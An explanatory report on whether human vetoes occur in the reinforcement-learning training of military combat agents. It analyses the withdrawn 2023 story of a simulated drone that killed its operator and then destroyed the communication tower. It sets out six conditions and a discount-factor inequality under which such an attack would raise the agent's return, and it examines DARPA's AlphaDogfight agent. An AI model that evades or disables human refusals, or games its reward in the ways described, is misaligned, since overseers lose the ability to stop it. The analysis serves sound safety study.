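# Whether human vetoes are part of the simulated reinforcement-learning training of military agents

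## How a human veto can be present in training or missing from it

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, usually in a simulator, receives a numerical score for the results, and changes its behaviour to raise that score. Military researchers use this method to train programs that fly aircraft, manoeuvre against opponents and aim weapons. Public descriptions of such systems usually add that a human must approve the use of force and can refuse it. These rules apply to the finished system, and a program can be subject to them without ever having encountered a refusal in training.

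An agent (the program under training) can learn to act against a human veto only if vetoes affect what it learns from. If refusals occur in the simulator and lower the agent's reward, and some action open to the agent makes them rarer, training can favour that action even though nobody intended it. A widely repeated story from 2023, about a simulated drone that attacked its own operator, presupposes a simulator with such refusals. For any real training set-up, the questions are therefore whether human refusals occur in it, whether they lower the agent's reward, and whether the agent can make them rarer. Much military training is unpublished, so some of the answers can only be inferred.

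### How an agent learns from reward

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the basic set-up as a loop between an agent and an environment. For a combat agent, the environment is a simulator that computes how aircraft, weapons and terrain behave. At each time step the simulator has a state, which includes positions, speeds, fuel and damage. The agent receives all or part of that state and picks an action, such as pulling the stick or firing. The simulator then computes the next state and returns a reward, which is a single number. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each situation. In most current systems it is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights.

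One complete run, from a starting position to an end condition such as a destroyed aircraft or an expired clock, is an episode. Training aims at a high return, the total over the run, and not at a high reward on any single step:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number below 1, and a reward is multiplied by it once for each step of delay. Later rewards count for almost nothing when γ is near 0 and almost as much as immediate ones when it is near 1. The discount factor matters for vetoes because a refusal rarely has its full effect at once. An agent that is refused permission to fire now loses points it would have received some steps later, and γ determines how much that loss counts.

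Many algorithms learn by estimating Q(s, a), the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. After each step, the algorithm corrects the estimate using the reward received and the estimated value of the next state. Over many runs, these corrections carry the effect of a late event back to the estimates for the earlier actions that led to it. An agent could therefore learn to steer away from a refusal long before it happens.

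Training makes an agent explore, sometimes by choosing actions at random, because an agent that always took the action with the best current estimate would miss better ones it had never tried. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, point out that a model-free agent, one that learns from experience without building a model of its environment, will not avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action or a similar one and been penalised for it. Likewise, such an agent cannot learn to end a human's refusals by cutting a radio link unless the simulator contains a link, the agent has an action that cuts it, and the agent tries that action while exploring.

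### Why combat agents learn in simulators

An untrained agent flies badly, but when it crashes in a simulator, the program starts another episode. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021) name high risk and complexity as long-standing obstacles to the use of AI in combat systems. To gather enough experience, they ran many copies of their simulator in parallel, each using a recent copy of the policy and adding its data to a shared store. The agent trained against other programs, including earlier versions of itself (self-play). Simulated engagements can also run much faster than real time if the physics is simple enough to compute quickly.

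It is hard to include a live human in this kind of training. *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2020) notes that learning from human interventions does not scale to complex environments in which the agent needs millions of observations. Saunders and colleagues point out that the environment has to run slowly enough for a person to step in, which may make the agent learn too slowly to be useful. One overseer also cannot follow dozens of runs at once.

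The usual solution is a simulated operator, a program that stands in for the human. It may be scripted with fixed rules or learned from data on real people. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues report in *Q-OIL* (2026) that most development of robots that learn from human corrections relies on such models because work with real robots and people is slow and expensive. A good model is hard to build, and Saunders and colleagues regard simulating how a person changes strategy in response to an AI system as an unsolved problem. A training team has to decide to include an operator and then pay for one, but it can leave the operator out without making any decision. Training without an operator is therefore the likely default, though this is an inference from cost and may not hold for a particular programme.

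### Approval, interruption and takeover

People can stop a machine at different moments, and the moment affects how much return the agent loses.

With an approval step, an action such as firing waits for a yes or a no. Saunders and colleagues give this a formal shape: at every time step a human sees the state and the proposed action, and can send a different action to the environment in its place. For a weapon, the substitute is normally not to fire. That too counts as an action, since designers commonly include "do nothing" among an agent's options, as Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues remark in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey of methods that check an agent's actions for safety. The veto cost, the return that the agent loses through the refusal, is then roughly the difference between two estimates:

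Q(s, fire) − Q(s, hold)

If the shot was unlikely to hit or would have wasted ammunition, the difference may be tiny or negative. An approval step can also reduce return when the operator approves the shot. If simulated time continues while the operator decides, a delay of k steps multiplies every later reward by a further factor of γ^k, and the target may have moved out of range.

An interruption stops an action that has already begun, such as an attack run that the human calls off partway. The agent stays in control and keeps the reward it has collected so far, but loses any reward that depended on finishing the action.

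In a takeover, the human takes control of the vehicle from the agent. If the episode ends at that moment, the agent receives no further reward. This is a heavy loss for an agent on its way to winning, but it may benefit one about to crash, because its remaining reward would have been negative. Takeovers in robotics research are often temporary. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) presents a method in which a human expert can steer for a few steps and then hand control back.

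Teegavarapu and colleagues split every intervention into two functions, one for when the person steps in and one for what the person then does. A plain refusal depends almost entirely on the first, because the human decides when to say no and the machine then holds. A takeover needs both, so a simulated operator that only refuses is much easier to write than one that can also fly.

### Four ways a veto can stand in relation to training

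*UniIntervene++* (2026), a paper on robots that learn under supervision, says in its review of earlier methods that an intervention can shape where the data come from, which corrective actions the robot executes, and how the results influence learning. Much of what an agent can learn about a veto depends on which of these the veto affects, if any.

The veto may be missing from training. In that case, the simulator contains aircraft, weapons and opponents, and every action the agent picks goes ahead. The approval step is only in the plan for using the finished system, so the agent can't learn during training to accept refusals or to get around them.

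A human veto may be present as action replacement. The agent proposes an action, the operator swaps it for another, and the training treats the swap as a change to the agent's choice rather than as an event in the environment. The distinction is partly about what the learning algorithm records at each step. Krasowski and colleagues list the options after a replacement: the proposed action, the executed action, or both, with or without a penalty. Suppose the agent proposes to fire, the operator refuses, and the aircraft holds. If the record contains only "hold", the algorithm gets a sound estimate of the value of holding but no evidence that the operator refuses proposals to fire. Whether the agent also learns to avoid refusals depends on the learning algorithm, as Langlois and Everitt show in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021).

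If the record instead lists "fire", the data show that firing in this state produced no shot and no points, much as they would show that firing out of range produced no hit. Langlois and Everitt observe that recording the action before its modification makes the intervention part of the environment's dynamics, and that algorithms which otherwise ignore interventions then learn to take account of them. A more detailed simulation gives the operator a state of its own, so that a refusal might lock the weapon for a while, send the aircraft home, or depend on a radio link that can fail. The agent can then learn which situations bring refusals and which of its actions make them rarer, including actions against the operator or the link if the simulator allows any. Recording the proposed action works for an operator who judges that action in the current state. In Langlois and Everitt's model, it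 does not work for an operator who inspects the agent's whole policy, say by testing how it would behave in other states, because that kind of intervention can't be reduced to a state transition.

The veto may also be present only as a term in the reward. The action goes ahead, and the score drops because a human objected. Saunders and colleagues used this arrangement as a comparison for actual blocking. The agent can learn from the penalty to do less of whatever draws objections, but the penalty does not distinguish conduct a human would accept from conduct a human fails to notice. Luo and colleagues give a negative reward to the step just before an intervention, and assume that people are more likely to intervene when the agent's action is bad. This assumption reduces the problem, but it may fail if the agent can influence what the operator sees.

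Real designs combine these arrangements. The main scheme of Saunders and colleagues both replaces the action and subtracts a penalty. In the method of Luo and colleagues, the human may take control after the penalised step, so the intervention affects what happens next as well as the reward. To classify a system, one therefore needs to know what the simulator does after a refusal, which action is recorded, and what happens to the reward, because the word "veto" in a system description doesn't specify any of these.

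### No veto, no incentive, and compliance

Three similar-sounding statements about a trained agent need different evidence. The narrowest is that no veto occurred in its training, which a complete description of the simulator and the reward would confirm or refute.

A different claim is that the agent has no incentive against vetoes. It has such an incentive if policies that avoid or defeat vetoes do better by the standard that the algorithm optimises. Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways an agent may get around overrides. It may steer towards states in which overrides constrain it less, for instance by hiding from oversight or disabling an off switch in advance. It may also avoid an override when it acts, either by choosing an action that does not trigger one or by following a policy whose structure merely looks acceptable to an overseer.

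If an agent learns only from its own simulated experience, and that experience contains no vetoes, training gives it no incentive to work against them. An agent that plans at the time of use, with a model of the world that includes the operator, could still in principle find a way around a veto without ever having encountered one. Including vetoes in training does not necessarily create an incentive against them. Langlois and Everitt prove that some learning objectives lead to policies that ignore overrides, even when overrides happened throughout training.

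Neither claim establishes that the agent will comply with a veto. If the weapon cannot release without a separate human signal, a refusal holds whatever the policy outputs. Where compliance depends on the agent, training without vetoes gives little reason to expect it, and the evidence has to come from tests in which somebody actually refuses. Krasowski and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents struggled in states unlike those of their training, and the moments after a refusal may well be unfamiliar in this way. Problems can also arise in familiar states, because a policy maps each situation to an action. If nothing in the agent's input registers the refusal, the input one step later is almost the same, so the policy is likely to propose the same shot again, which the operator might mistake for insistence.

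## The 2023 story of a drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a drone that learned in simulation to destroy missile sites. In his account, a human operator sometimes refused it permission to attack, and the drone killed the operator. The Air Force soon denied that any such simulation had taken place, and Hamilton withdrew the claim. The story is still useful as a description of a training set-up, because it is detailed enough to show what a simulator would have to contain for an agent to learn to attack the person who refuses it permission.

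### Hamilton's account

Hamilton spoke at the Future Combat Air and Space Capabilities Summit, which the Royal Aeronautical Society held on 23 and 24 May. He had worked on the system that automatically keeps F-16s from hitting the ground, and he headed an operations group at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, where the Air Force tests drones and autonomous flight. *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, the Society's account of the event by Robinson and Bridgewater, reports that he warned against relying too much on AI because it is easy to deceive and comes up with unexpected strategies.

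The drone in his example had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human giving the final go or no-go. It received points for destroying sites, but the operator sometimes told it to leave one alone. "It killed the operator because that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective," Hamilton said. The trainers then took points away for killing the operator, and the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

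The phrase "higher mission", which made the drone sound wilful, may not be Hamilton's. Robinson and Bridgewater wrote, in their own summary of the talk, that the AI had decided the refusals were interfering with its "higher mission". Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report 'Anecdotal'* (2023) printed that sentence as a quotation from Hamilton. The Society's direct quotations from him are mostly about points, although he also spoke of the system "realising" that the operator sometimes stood in its way.

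### The correction and the denial

The story spread on Thursday 1 June, when Vice News ran it with a headline about a drone going rogue in an Air Force test. The next day the Society added a correction to its page. Hamilton now said that he had misspoken and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military, according to *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed...* (Tuquero, 2023). He said the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, either in reality or in simulation. But he maintained that nobody needed to run the experiment to see that the drone's attack was "a plausible outcome".

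Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokesperson, told Full Fact that the department had conducted no such simulations (*The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators*, 2023). She said Hamilton had meant his remarks as an anecdote and that others had taken them out of context.

The denial is credible because the only known source for the event has withdrawn the claim. Fact-checkers at the British broadcaster Channel 4 found no evidence that the simulation took place and strong evidence that it did not, though they acknowledged that they had no access to the records of every military experiment. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was A "Thought Experiment"* noted that a press office at headquarters might not know about an obscure, purely virtual test at Eglin. The outlet asked the test wing there and had received no answer by its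 update of 2 June. These uncertainties keep the denial from being conclusive, but they are not evidence that the test happened. Full Fact could not find out who outside the military had devised the thought experiment, so Hamilton's few sentences cannot be compared with a fuller version.

### What the sceptics objected to

The BBC's *US Air Force denies AI drone attacked operator in test* reports that all the defence and AI experts its reporter called were very sceptical of the story. People on social media suggested that if anything had happened, it was probably a planned scenario rather than a system learning from its results. In that case, the attack would have come from the scenario's writers and would not be evidence of what a reward can produce.

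Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, did not think the incident could have happened as described. He told DefenseScoop (*What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled drone*, 2023) that he had taken it for the kind of what-if discussion officers hold around a table. He also argued that the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons would have caught such behaviour. That argument concerns weapons the department develops and fields, and it has less force for an experimental agent in a simulator, where one would hope to discover such behaviour. Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that one of her first thoughts was that this is why people test in simulation.

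Steve Wright, a professor of aerospace engineering at the University of the West of England, told the BBC that aircraft designers always include a second computer, programmed by older methods, which can cut off the first if it does something strange. Such a computer might well stop a real drone, but it would affect what the agent learns only if the simulator also contained it. Its interventions could then lower the agent's score, just as an operator's refusals do.

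Other objections concern gaps in the set-up. The War Zone asked why the drone only lost points for attacking its own side when the designers could have made such attacks impossible, and whether it had been able to rewrite its own parameters. Tom's Hardware, in *US Military Drone AI Simulation Reportedly Turned on Its Human Operator*, asked whether the operator had approved the attack on himself. These questions have answers only if the simulator was built in a fairly specific way.

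### Six conditions for the story to happen

Hamilton did not name the learning algorithm, the length of a run or the actions available to the drone, so one has to infer them from what the drone supposedly did. For ordinary reinforcement learning to produce that behaviour, the simulator must include an operator who sometimes refuses, those refusals must reduce the agent's reward, and some available action must make them rarer. The agent also has to try that action while exploring, the resulting gain has to arrive within the period over which the agent's reward is counted, and the algorithm has to attribute the gain to the action. If any of these six conditions is missing, training cannot favour the attack as a way to avoid refusals.

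The operator in the story approved some sites and "at times" refused others, and the story depends on this mixture. If the operator never refused, the drone would gain nothing by removing him. If he always refused, the drone would earn points so rarely that it might never learn that destroying a site earns them. The drone would also have to encounter refusals over more runs than a live human could sit through, so the operator was presumably a program that followed rules someone had written for when to refuse.

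The drone lost reward when the operator refused a strike because, in Hamilton's words, "it got its points by killing that threat". But a refusal reduced its score only if it prevented the shot. A drone that could ignore the operator without losing points would do best to fire at the site and leave the operator alone. The score must also have counted every destroyed site, approved or not. If only approved kills had earned points, the drone would have gained nothing by killing the operator, whose approval it needed.

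An attack could make refusals rarer only if the simulator included the operator and the tower as objects that a weapon could destroy, and if destroying them stopped the messages. The approval step must have covered shots at missile sites but not shots at the operator, which answers the question from Tom's Hardware. The drone did not have to rewrite anything, because nothing blocked its shots at the operator or the tower. Silence must also have counted as permission. If each shot had needed a yes, killing the operator or cutting the link would have ended the approvals along with the refusals, and the drone could have destroyed no more sites. Hamilton's account is unclear on this point. It begins with an operator who says yes to a target, which sounds like a weapon that waits for approval, but its ending makes sense only if the drone may fire unless someone tells it not to.

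The attack itself earns nothing. It takes time that the drone could have spent on missile sites, and it pays off only through the sites that the drone can destroy afterwards. The simulated run therefore has to continue after the operator's death, and the discount factor γ has to be high enough for the later points to count. Suppose that missile sites keep turning up over a long run, that the operator refuses a fraction p of them, and that attacking him takes k steps and ends all refusals. Call the return from a run without any refusals V. If the drone leaves the operator alone, it can expect (1 − p)V. If it attacks him first, it collects the whole of V, but k steps later, which makes it worth γ^k V. Without a penalty, the attack raises the return if

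γ^k > 1 − p

With a refusal rate of 30 per cent and an attack that takes 20 steps, the right-hand side is 0.70. At a discount factor of 0.99 the left-hand side is about 0.82, so the drone gets a higher return by attacking. At 0.95 it is about 0.36, and the drone does better to accept the refusals. The same calculation applies to the second half of the story, where killing the operator is penalised. At a discount factor of 0.99 the attack gains about 12 per cent of V, so any penalty larger than that, discounted to the moment of choice, makes killing the operator worse than accepting the refusals. The weakness of penalising one named act is that attacking the tower carries no penalty and still gives a higher return if the tower takes about as long to reach.

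Training can reinforce an attack on the operator only after the drone has tried one during exploration, so a model-free agent must have fired on the operator in some run before it had any reason to. Hamilton's wording suggests instead that the drone worked out who was in its way. The odds of a chance attack depend on how the designers defined the actions. If one action is "attack target 7" and the operator is on the target list, the drone will soon pick it at random. If the drone controls a stick and a trigger, an attack is a long series of movements. With ten options at each step, the chance of picking one particular series of 20 at random is one in 10^20. The odds of an attack are better than that because many different series would work, and much better if the drone already knows how to fly to a missile site and shoot at it. The drone would also have to discover the attack on the tower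 by chance.

Finally, the algorithm has to connect the attack with points that arrive much later, mixed in with points that the drone would have earned anyway. This depends heavily on what the drone can observe. If nothing in its input shows whether the operator is alive, an algorithm that corrects each estimate by the estimated value of the next situation gets the same next value either way, so the attack receives no credit. An algorithm that learns from the total return of each run can still detect the difference, though it may need many runs to separate it from luck. Langlois and Everitt also proved that some learning rules ignore overrides altogether. Hamilton's drone attacked the tower even though this earned no points in itself, so its algorithm must have traced the later gains back to the tower's destruction.

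### How plausible the story is

All six conditions can hold at once, and the drone would then need no hostility or insight to behave as Hamilton described. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, who once helped to write Pentagon policy on autonomous systems, was sceptical of the story when he first heard it. He told DefenseScoop that reinforcement-learning agents often do surprising things, but rarely because they have understood their situation and turned on their controller. More often they take directions literally or exploit a flaw in the reward. One of his favourite examples is a program that played Tetris and paused the game before the last brick fell, so that it never lost. Like Hamilton's drone, the program had a bad outcome to avoid, and its possible actions happened to include one that avoided it.

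Hamilton's claim that the outcome is plausible is therefore sound as a warning about reward design. Anyone who scores an agent on destroyed targets and lets it shoot at an operator who blocks some of them should expect trouble, even without running the simulation. Michael Horowitz, then director of the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, defended the thought experiment on similar grounds, as a way to work through a safety problem before a simulation exists. Rewards can also go wrong when no human refuses anything. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) gives an invented example in which a system that has to reduce the sound of gunfire in a conflict zone starts attacking building sites and fireworks.

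The story is much weaker as a prediction about existing training. The Tetris program found a pause button that was already part of the game, whereas somebody would have to add an operator who refuses to a combat simulator. The simulator would also have to place the operator where a weapon can reach him, connect him to the drone by a link that can break, and treat a broken link as permission to fire. Some of these parts could be there for other reasons. A simulator for attacks on air defences may well include friendly ground stations, as well as radio links, since jamming matters in such missions. A team could therefore build most of the set-up unintentionally, but somebody would still have to add the refusals. In DARPA's AlphaDogfight, for example, the reward did not involve a human.

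Looking back at the episode later in 2023, Undark's *The Military's Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence* suggested that the scenario might not be so far-fetched. It cited Hamilton's own remark that the outcome was plausible, which is the judgement in dispute, and added that AI tools are becoming more powerful and, according to some critics, harder to control. This last point is too general to show that any particular simulator meets the six conditions. Shanahan's doubts can be reconciled with Scharre's account of reward hacks, because Shanahan was talking about what the military would build and Scharre about what agents do with the rewards they get. The Air Force's denial doesn't show which reading is right either, because it covers simulations like the one in the story and leaves open whether any of the service's other agents have trained with a simulated human who can veto their actions.

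## DARPA's AlphaDogfight: a reward with no human in it

For most military agents, outsiders cannot check whether a simulated human ever vetoed an action during training. Lockheed Martin's PHANG-MAN, which learned to fly a simulated F-16 in close combat, is an exception. Pope and colleagues, who built it, published the simulator's rules, the agent's inputs and controls, and the components of its reward. The agent is a historical case from 2020, but the description is detailed enough to check each part of the set-up for a human veto.

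PHANG-MAN was one of eight entries in the AlphaDogfight Trials, a competition that DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, held in 2019 and 2020. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe the competition in *AlphaDogfight Trials* as a way to reduce risk before a larger programme, Air Combat Evolution, which was to move such agents from simulation to small drones and then to full-size aircraft. Their employer, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), built the simulator in which all the teams competed.

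### Two aircraft and a clock

Each episode is a fight between two F-16s that lasts at most 300 seconds. The agents send new control inputs 50 times per simulated second, so a full episode has 15,000 steps. Each aircraft starts with a health of 1 and loses when its health reaches zero, either through damage or because it drops below 1,000 feet. The fight is a draw if time runs out.

The simulator gives the agent its own position, speed, acceleration, attitude (how the aircraft is tilted and where it points), control surface state, thrust, fuel and health. It also gives the opponent's position, velocity, attitude and health. These values have none of the errors of a real sensor. The team added some derived quantities, such as the bearing to the opponent and the change in many values over the previous ten steps. Nothing in the published list of inputs describes a ground station, a radio link,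 a message or any third party.

The agent sets continuous values for the throttle, ailerons, elevator and rudder. The ailerons roll the aircraft, the elevator pitches its nose up or down, and the rudder swings the nose sideways.

### A gun without a trigger

None of the four controls fires a weapon. The simulator represents the gun as a cone 2 degrees wide that extends from the aircraft's nose. An opponent loses health whenever it is inside the cone at a distance d of between 500 and 3,000 feet. The damage per second is

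(3000 − d) / 2500

At 1,000 feet the damage rate is 0.8 per second, so an opponent with full health lasts 1.25 seconds. At 2,500 feet the rate is 0.2, and the same opponent lasts five seconds. Closer than 500 feet, the damage is zero. Pope and colleagues write that the agent "isn't truly taking shots" on its opponent.

The cone made training easier because, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans*, the teams did not have to teach an agent when to pull the trigger. Benjamin Bell, the lead developer at Heron Systems, the winning team, said that data for that decision are "really sparse".

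There was also no firing decision for a human to approve, because PHANG-MAN only steers and damage depends on where its nose points. To prevent a kill, a human would have to take over the controls or switch off the damage cone, and the published simulator provides for neither.

### What earned the agent points

PHANG-MAN has two layers of policies. The lower layer has three, each of which can fly a whole fight in its own style. The control-zone policy tries to get behind the opponent and stay there, which makes it almost impossible for the opponent to escape. The aggressive shooter takes high-scoring shots from the side or head-on, at the risk of a counter-attack. The conservative shooter gives near and far shots equal weight and tries to hold a position where it can keep scoring. The upper layer is a policy selector that chooses, ten times a second, which of the three should fly.

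Pope and colleagues built the rewards of the lower policies from seven components:

| Component | Effect on the reward | Policies that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Relative position | Rises when the agent is behind the opponent and pointing at it, falls when the positions are reversed | Control zone |
| Track angle | Falls when the nose points away from the opponent | Both shooters |
| Closure | Rises when the agent closes in during a pursuit, falls when it gets closer to an opponent that is pursuing it | Control zone |
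| Own gun geometry | Rises when the opponent is near the line of the nose and within range | All three |
| Opponent's gun geometry | Falls when the opponent has the agent in that position | All three |
| Minimum altitude | Falls below a set height | All three |
| Too close | Falls when the agent comes within a set distance at certain angles | Control zone |

The simulator can calculate all of these from the positions and movements of the two aircraft. None depends on a human order, approval or objection. The selector's reward is also mostly gun geometry, with a track-angle term to guide it between shots.

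The "too close" component was meant to stop the agent from overshooting an opponent it was chasing, not to serve as a safety rule. Human pilots in training do have safety rules, which forbid them to pass within 500 feet of each other or to shoot at angles of more than 135 degrees. Aviation Week reports that the simulator contained neither limit, and that Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who managed the programme at DARPA, said both aircraft routinely broke them in the match between Heron's agent and a human pilot. The scoring did not include the limits either, so they had no effect on the agents.

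If a human had been able to switch off the gun's cone, PHANG-MAN might have lost no reward, judging by the published description. The gun component of its reward depends on angle and distance, not on the health the opponent loses, so the agent would have kept collecting points with the gun disabled. The veto could even have raised its total reward, because an undamaged opponent stays in the fight and can yield points for longer. This is an inference, and it would fail if the surviving opponent turned round and gained the advantage. The competition's official score, by contrast, averaged the damage to the opponent over the 300 seconds and gave nothing to an agent that had been destroyed. With the gun disabled, only the health the opponent lost by flying too low would have counted towards that score.

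### Training and results

No human took part in the simulation while PHANG-MAN trained. Its opponents were copies of itself and a pool of thirty other agents, from which a curriculum picked according to performance. APL also supplied the teams with practice opponents of increasing skill. The simplest flew straight and level like a cruise missile, the middle ones followed scripts, and the best had learned by self-play "without human input", according to DeMay and colleagues. The control-zone policy trained for up to four weeks. The team then froze the lower policies and trained the selector on top of them, which took three or four days for the last versions.

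The final event took place from 18 to 20 August 2020. PHANG-MAN beat PhysicsAI's agent 13 to 2 in the semi-final and lost the final to Heron's agent 16 to 4. It also won all five fights against a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course, who flew with a virtual-reality headset. The better-known match, which DARPA broadcast, was a separate 5–0 win by Heron's agent. The pilot was the only human in any of these fights, and he was an opponent with no authority over the agent. He could not influence its training either, because the rules did not allow agents to learn during the events.

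The final also exposed a fault in the design. PHANG-MAN scored 7 per cent more shots than Heron's agent, but from further away, so they did less damage. Inside 800 feet it tended to break off and look for a better position while its opponent kept attacking. Pope and colleagues suspect that this came from training with ten times the normal health, which made a head-on exchange of fire much easier to survive. They also left the opponent's health out of the agent's inputs, although the simulator provided it, and gave no reward for finishing the opponent off. They write that this inadvertently trained the agent to give away near-victories. DeMay and colleagues warn more generally that rewards shaped by expert knowledge often encourage unintended behaviour, though in this case the behaviour had nothing to do with a human.

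### How far ahead the agent looked

PHANG-MAN's discount factor was 0.99, but what that means in seconds depends on how often the agent makes a decision. With f decisions per second, a reward t seconds away has the weight

γ^(f × t)

For the lower policies, f is 50. A reward ten seconds away is 500 steps away and counts for 0.99^500, or about 0.7 per cent of its value. The selector makes ten decisions a second, so the same delay is only 100 steps and the reward keeps about 37 per cent of its value. A reward a minute away counts for about 0.2 per cent to the selector and for practically nothing to the lower policies. (This assumes that the selector's discount applied once per selection, as the published settings suggest.)

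*Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) gives a common rule of thumb that an agent's time horizon is about 1/(1 − γ) steps. For PHANG-MAN that is 100 steps, which is two seconds of flight for the lower policies and ten seconds for the selector.

PHANG-MAN could still learn manoeuvres that take longer than two seconds because its reward gave points for progress along the way. Turning towards the opponent improves the angle at once, which earns points long before the first hit. The selector seems to have done worse without this guidance. One late version learned from gun geometry alone, and against three test opponents its wins exceeded its losses by 91. Two versions with added terms for track angle and altitude had margins of 119 and 126. The starting positions in training also changed, so the reward may not explain the whole difference, but the result fits the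 general difficulty of learning from rare rewards.

The simulator contained no veto, so the consequences of adding one have to be inferred. Under the inequality for Hamilton's drone, γ^k > 1 − p, attacking an operator who refuses 30 per cent of the time brings a net gain only if the attack takes at most 35 steps. That is 0.7 seconds for one of PHANG-MAN's lower policies and 3.5 seconds for the selector. Even if the operator refused nine shots out of ten, the limits would be only about 4.6 and 23 seconds. The formula also assumes a steady supply of targets, but PHANG-MAN had a single opponent per episode, so the gain from getting rid of an operator would probably have been even smaller.

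A short horizon is weak protection, however, because nobody chose it with vetoes in mind and a small change in one setting would remove it. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine Mode* (2026) adjusts the discount factor to the decision rate so that the horizon stays the same in physical time. By its formula, a factor of 0.998 would give PHANG-MAN's lower policies a horizon of ten seconds, and one of about 0.9997 would give them a minute. According to the paper, a longer horizon also makes learning harder, because credit for each reward must be divided among more actions. A team would therefore have some reason to keep the horizon short, but a mission longer than a dogfight might require a longer one.

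*MONA* (2025), a paper on preventing agents from exploiting their rewards through multi-step plans, also warns that optimising over a short horizon removes the incentive for such plans but does not guarantee that the agent will never carry one out. If the first steps of a plan also earn reward in the short term, the agent may take them without planning the rest, and then need to look only a little further ahead to complete the plan. For example, in a simulator where the radio link can break, a low approach behind a ridge might give the agent a better angle on its target and also cut it off from the operator. Training would then reinforce the approach because of the better angle, with the loss of contact as a side effect.

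### PHANG-MAN and the six conditions

PHANG-MAN could not have learned to avoid a veto in training, because its training failed the first three of the six conditions that the rogue drone story requires. The simulator had no operator, so no refusal could reduce the agent's reward and no action could make refusals rarer.

The fourth condition, exploration, would have been the easiest to meet if the others had held. PHANG-MAN learned with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that adds a bonus for varied behaviour to the reward, and many episodes began from random positions and speeds. But its four controls only move the aircraft, so all it could have tried against an operator was flying somewhere or pointing its nose at something. The fifth condition, that the gain arrives soon enough to count, would hold only for very quick attacks. The bonus for varied behaviour makes this condition slightly harder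 to meet, because it keeps the agent choosing among options of nearly equal value, and a heavily discounted gain makes one option only slightly better than another.

The sixth condition, credit for the attack, would probably also have failed. Soft actor-critic learns from the estimated value of the next situation, and PHANG-MAN's inputs could not have shown whether an operator was still present. Similarly, without a health reading, PHANG-MAN could not distinguish a nearly beaten opponent from an undamaged one in the final.

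The agent could not have complied with an instruction to break off, because its inputs had no way to represent one. Anyone who wanted to stop it would have had to override its controls from outside, and how it would have behaved after regaining control is unknown.

### People between the runs

Human judgement shaped PHANG-MAN only outside the episodes. Retired fighter pilots contributed the knowledge behind the control-zone policy's reward. During development, experts watched playbacks of the agent's fights, and the team changed the reward functions in response before training again. Other teams worked similarly. The Georgia Tech Research Institute, which came sixth, interviewed fighter pilots and turned their knowledge into equations (GTRI, 2020).

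An expert's objection to a manoeuvre in a playback is a refusal in a sense, but it comes after the fight is over and doesn't reduce the return the agent collected. The next round of training uses a different reward function, and the agent gets no information about who changed it or why. Nothing the agent does during an episode can make the expert less likely to object, so training doesn't reinforce attempts to avoid objections.

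Choosing between versions may still create some pressure to please the experts. If a team keeps only the agents whose playbacks the experts like, it selects for looking good in playbacks, which is not quite the same as flying well. The effect was probably negligible here, because Pope and colleagues list only about a dozen versions of the full agent, and choosing among so few exerts far less pressure than millions of training steps. The experts could also check their impressions against win rates. The effect could grow if a program generated thousands of versions and filtered them by human ratings.

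DARPA did plan for a human to have authority over the agent. In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), Javorsek describes a pilot who acts as a battle manager and supervises several aircraft while agents handle tasks such as dogfighting. Pope and colleagues thought PHANG-MAN could become a trustworthy co-pilot or wingman. To prepare it for real flight, they planned to add imperfect information, random variation in the environment and other types of aircraft to the simulator, but they don't list a supervising pilot among the changes. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that the company's later agents have flown 27 intercepts in a real aircraft, but it doesn't specify the reward they trained on or whether their simulator contained a human who could stop them.

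## Published combat simulators: who is in the environment and who is not

PHANG-MAN had no trigger, so its simulator contained no firing decision for a human to veto. Other published simulators let an agent decide when to fire. *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) describes one for combat beyond visual range, in which aircraft fight with long-range missiles. Every 0.4 seconds, the agent chooses whether to fire and how to change its heading, altitude and speed. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Dogfight*, trained an agent to chase an aircraft, lock on to it and launch a single missile. Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2023), in *Autonomous Agent for Beyond Visual Range Air Combat*, proposed an agent for the Brazilian Air Force's simulator that chooses among six tactics, including "Fire".

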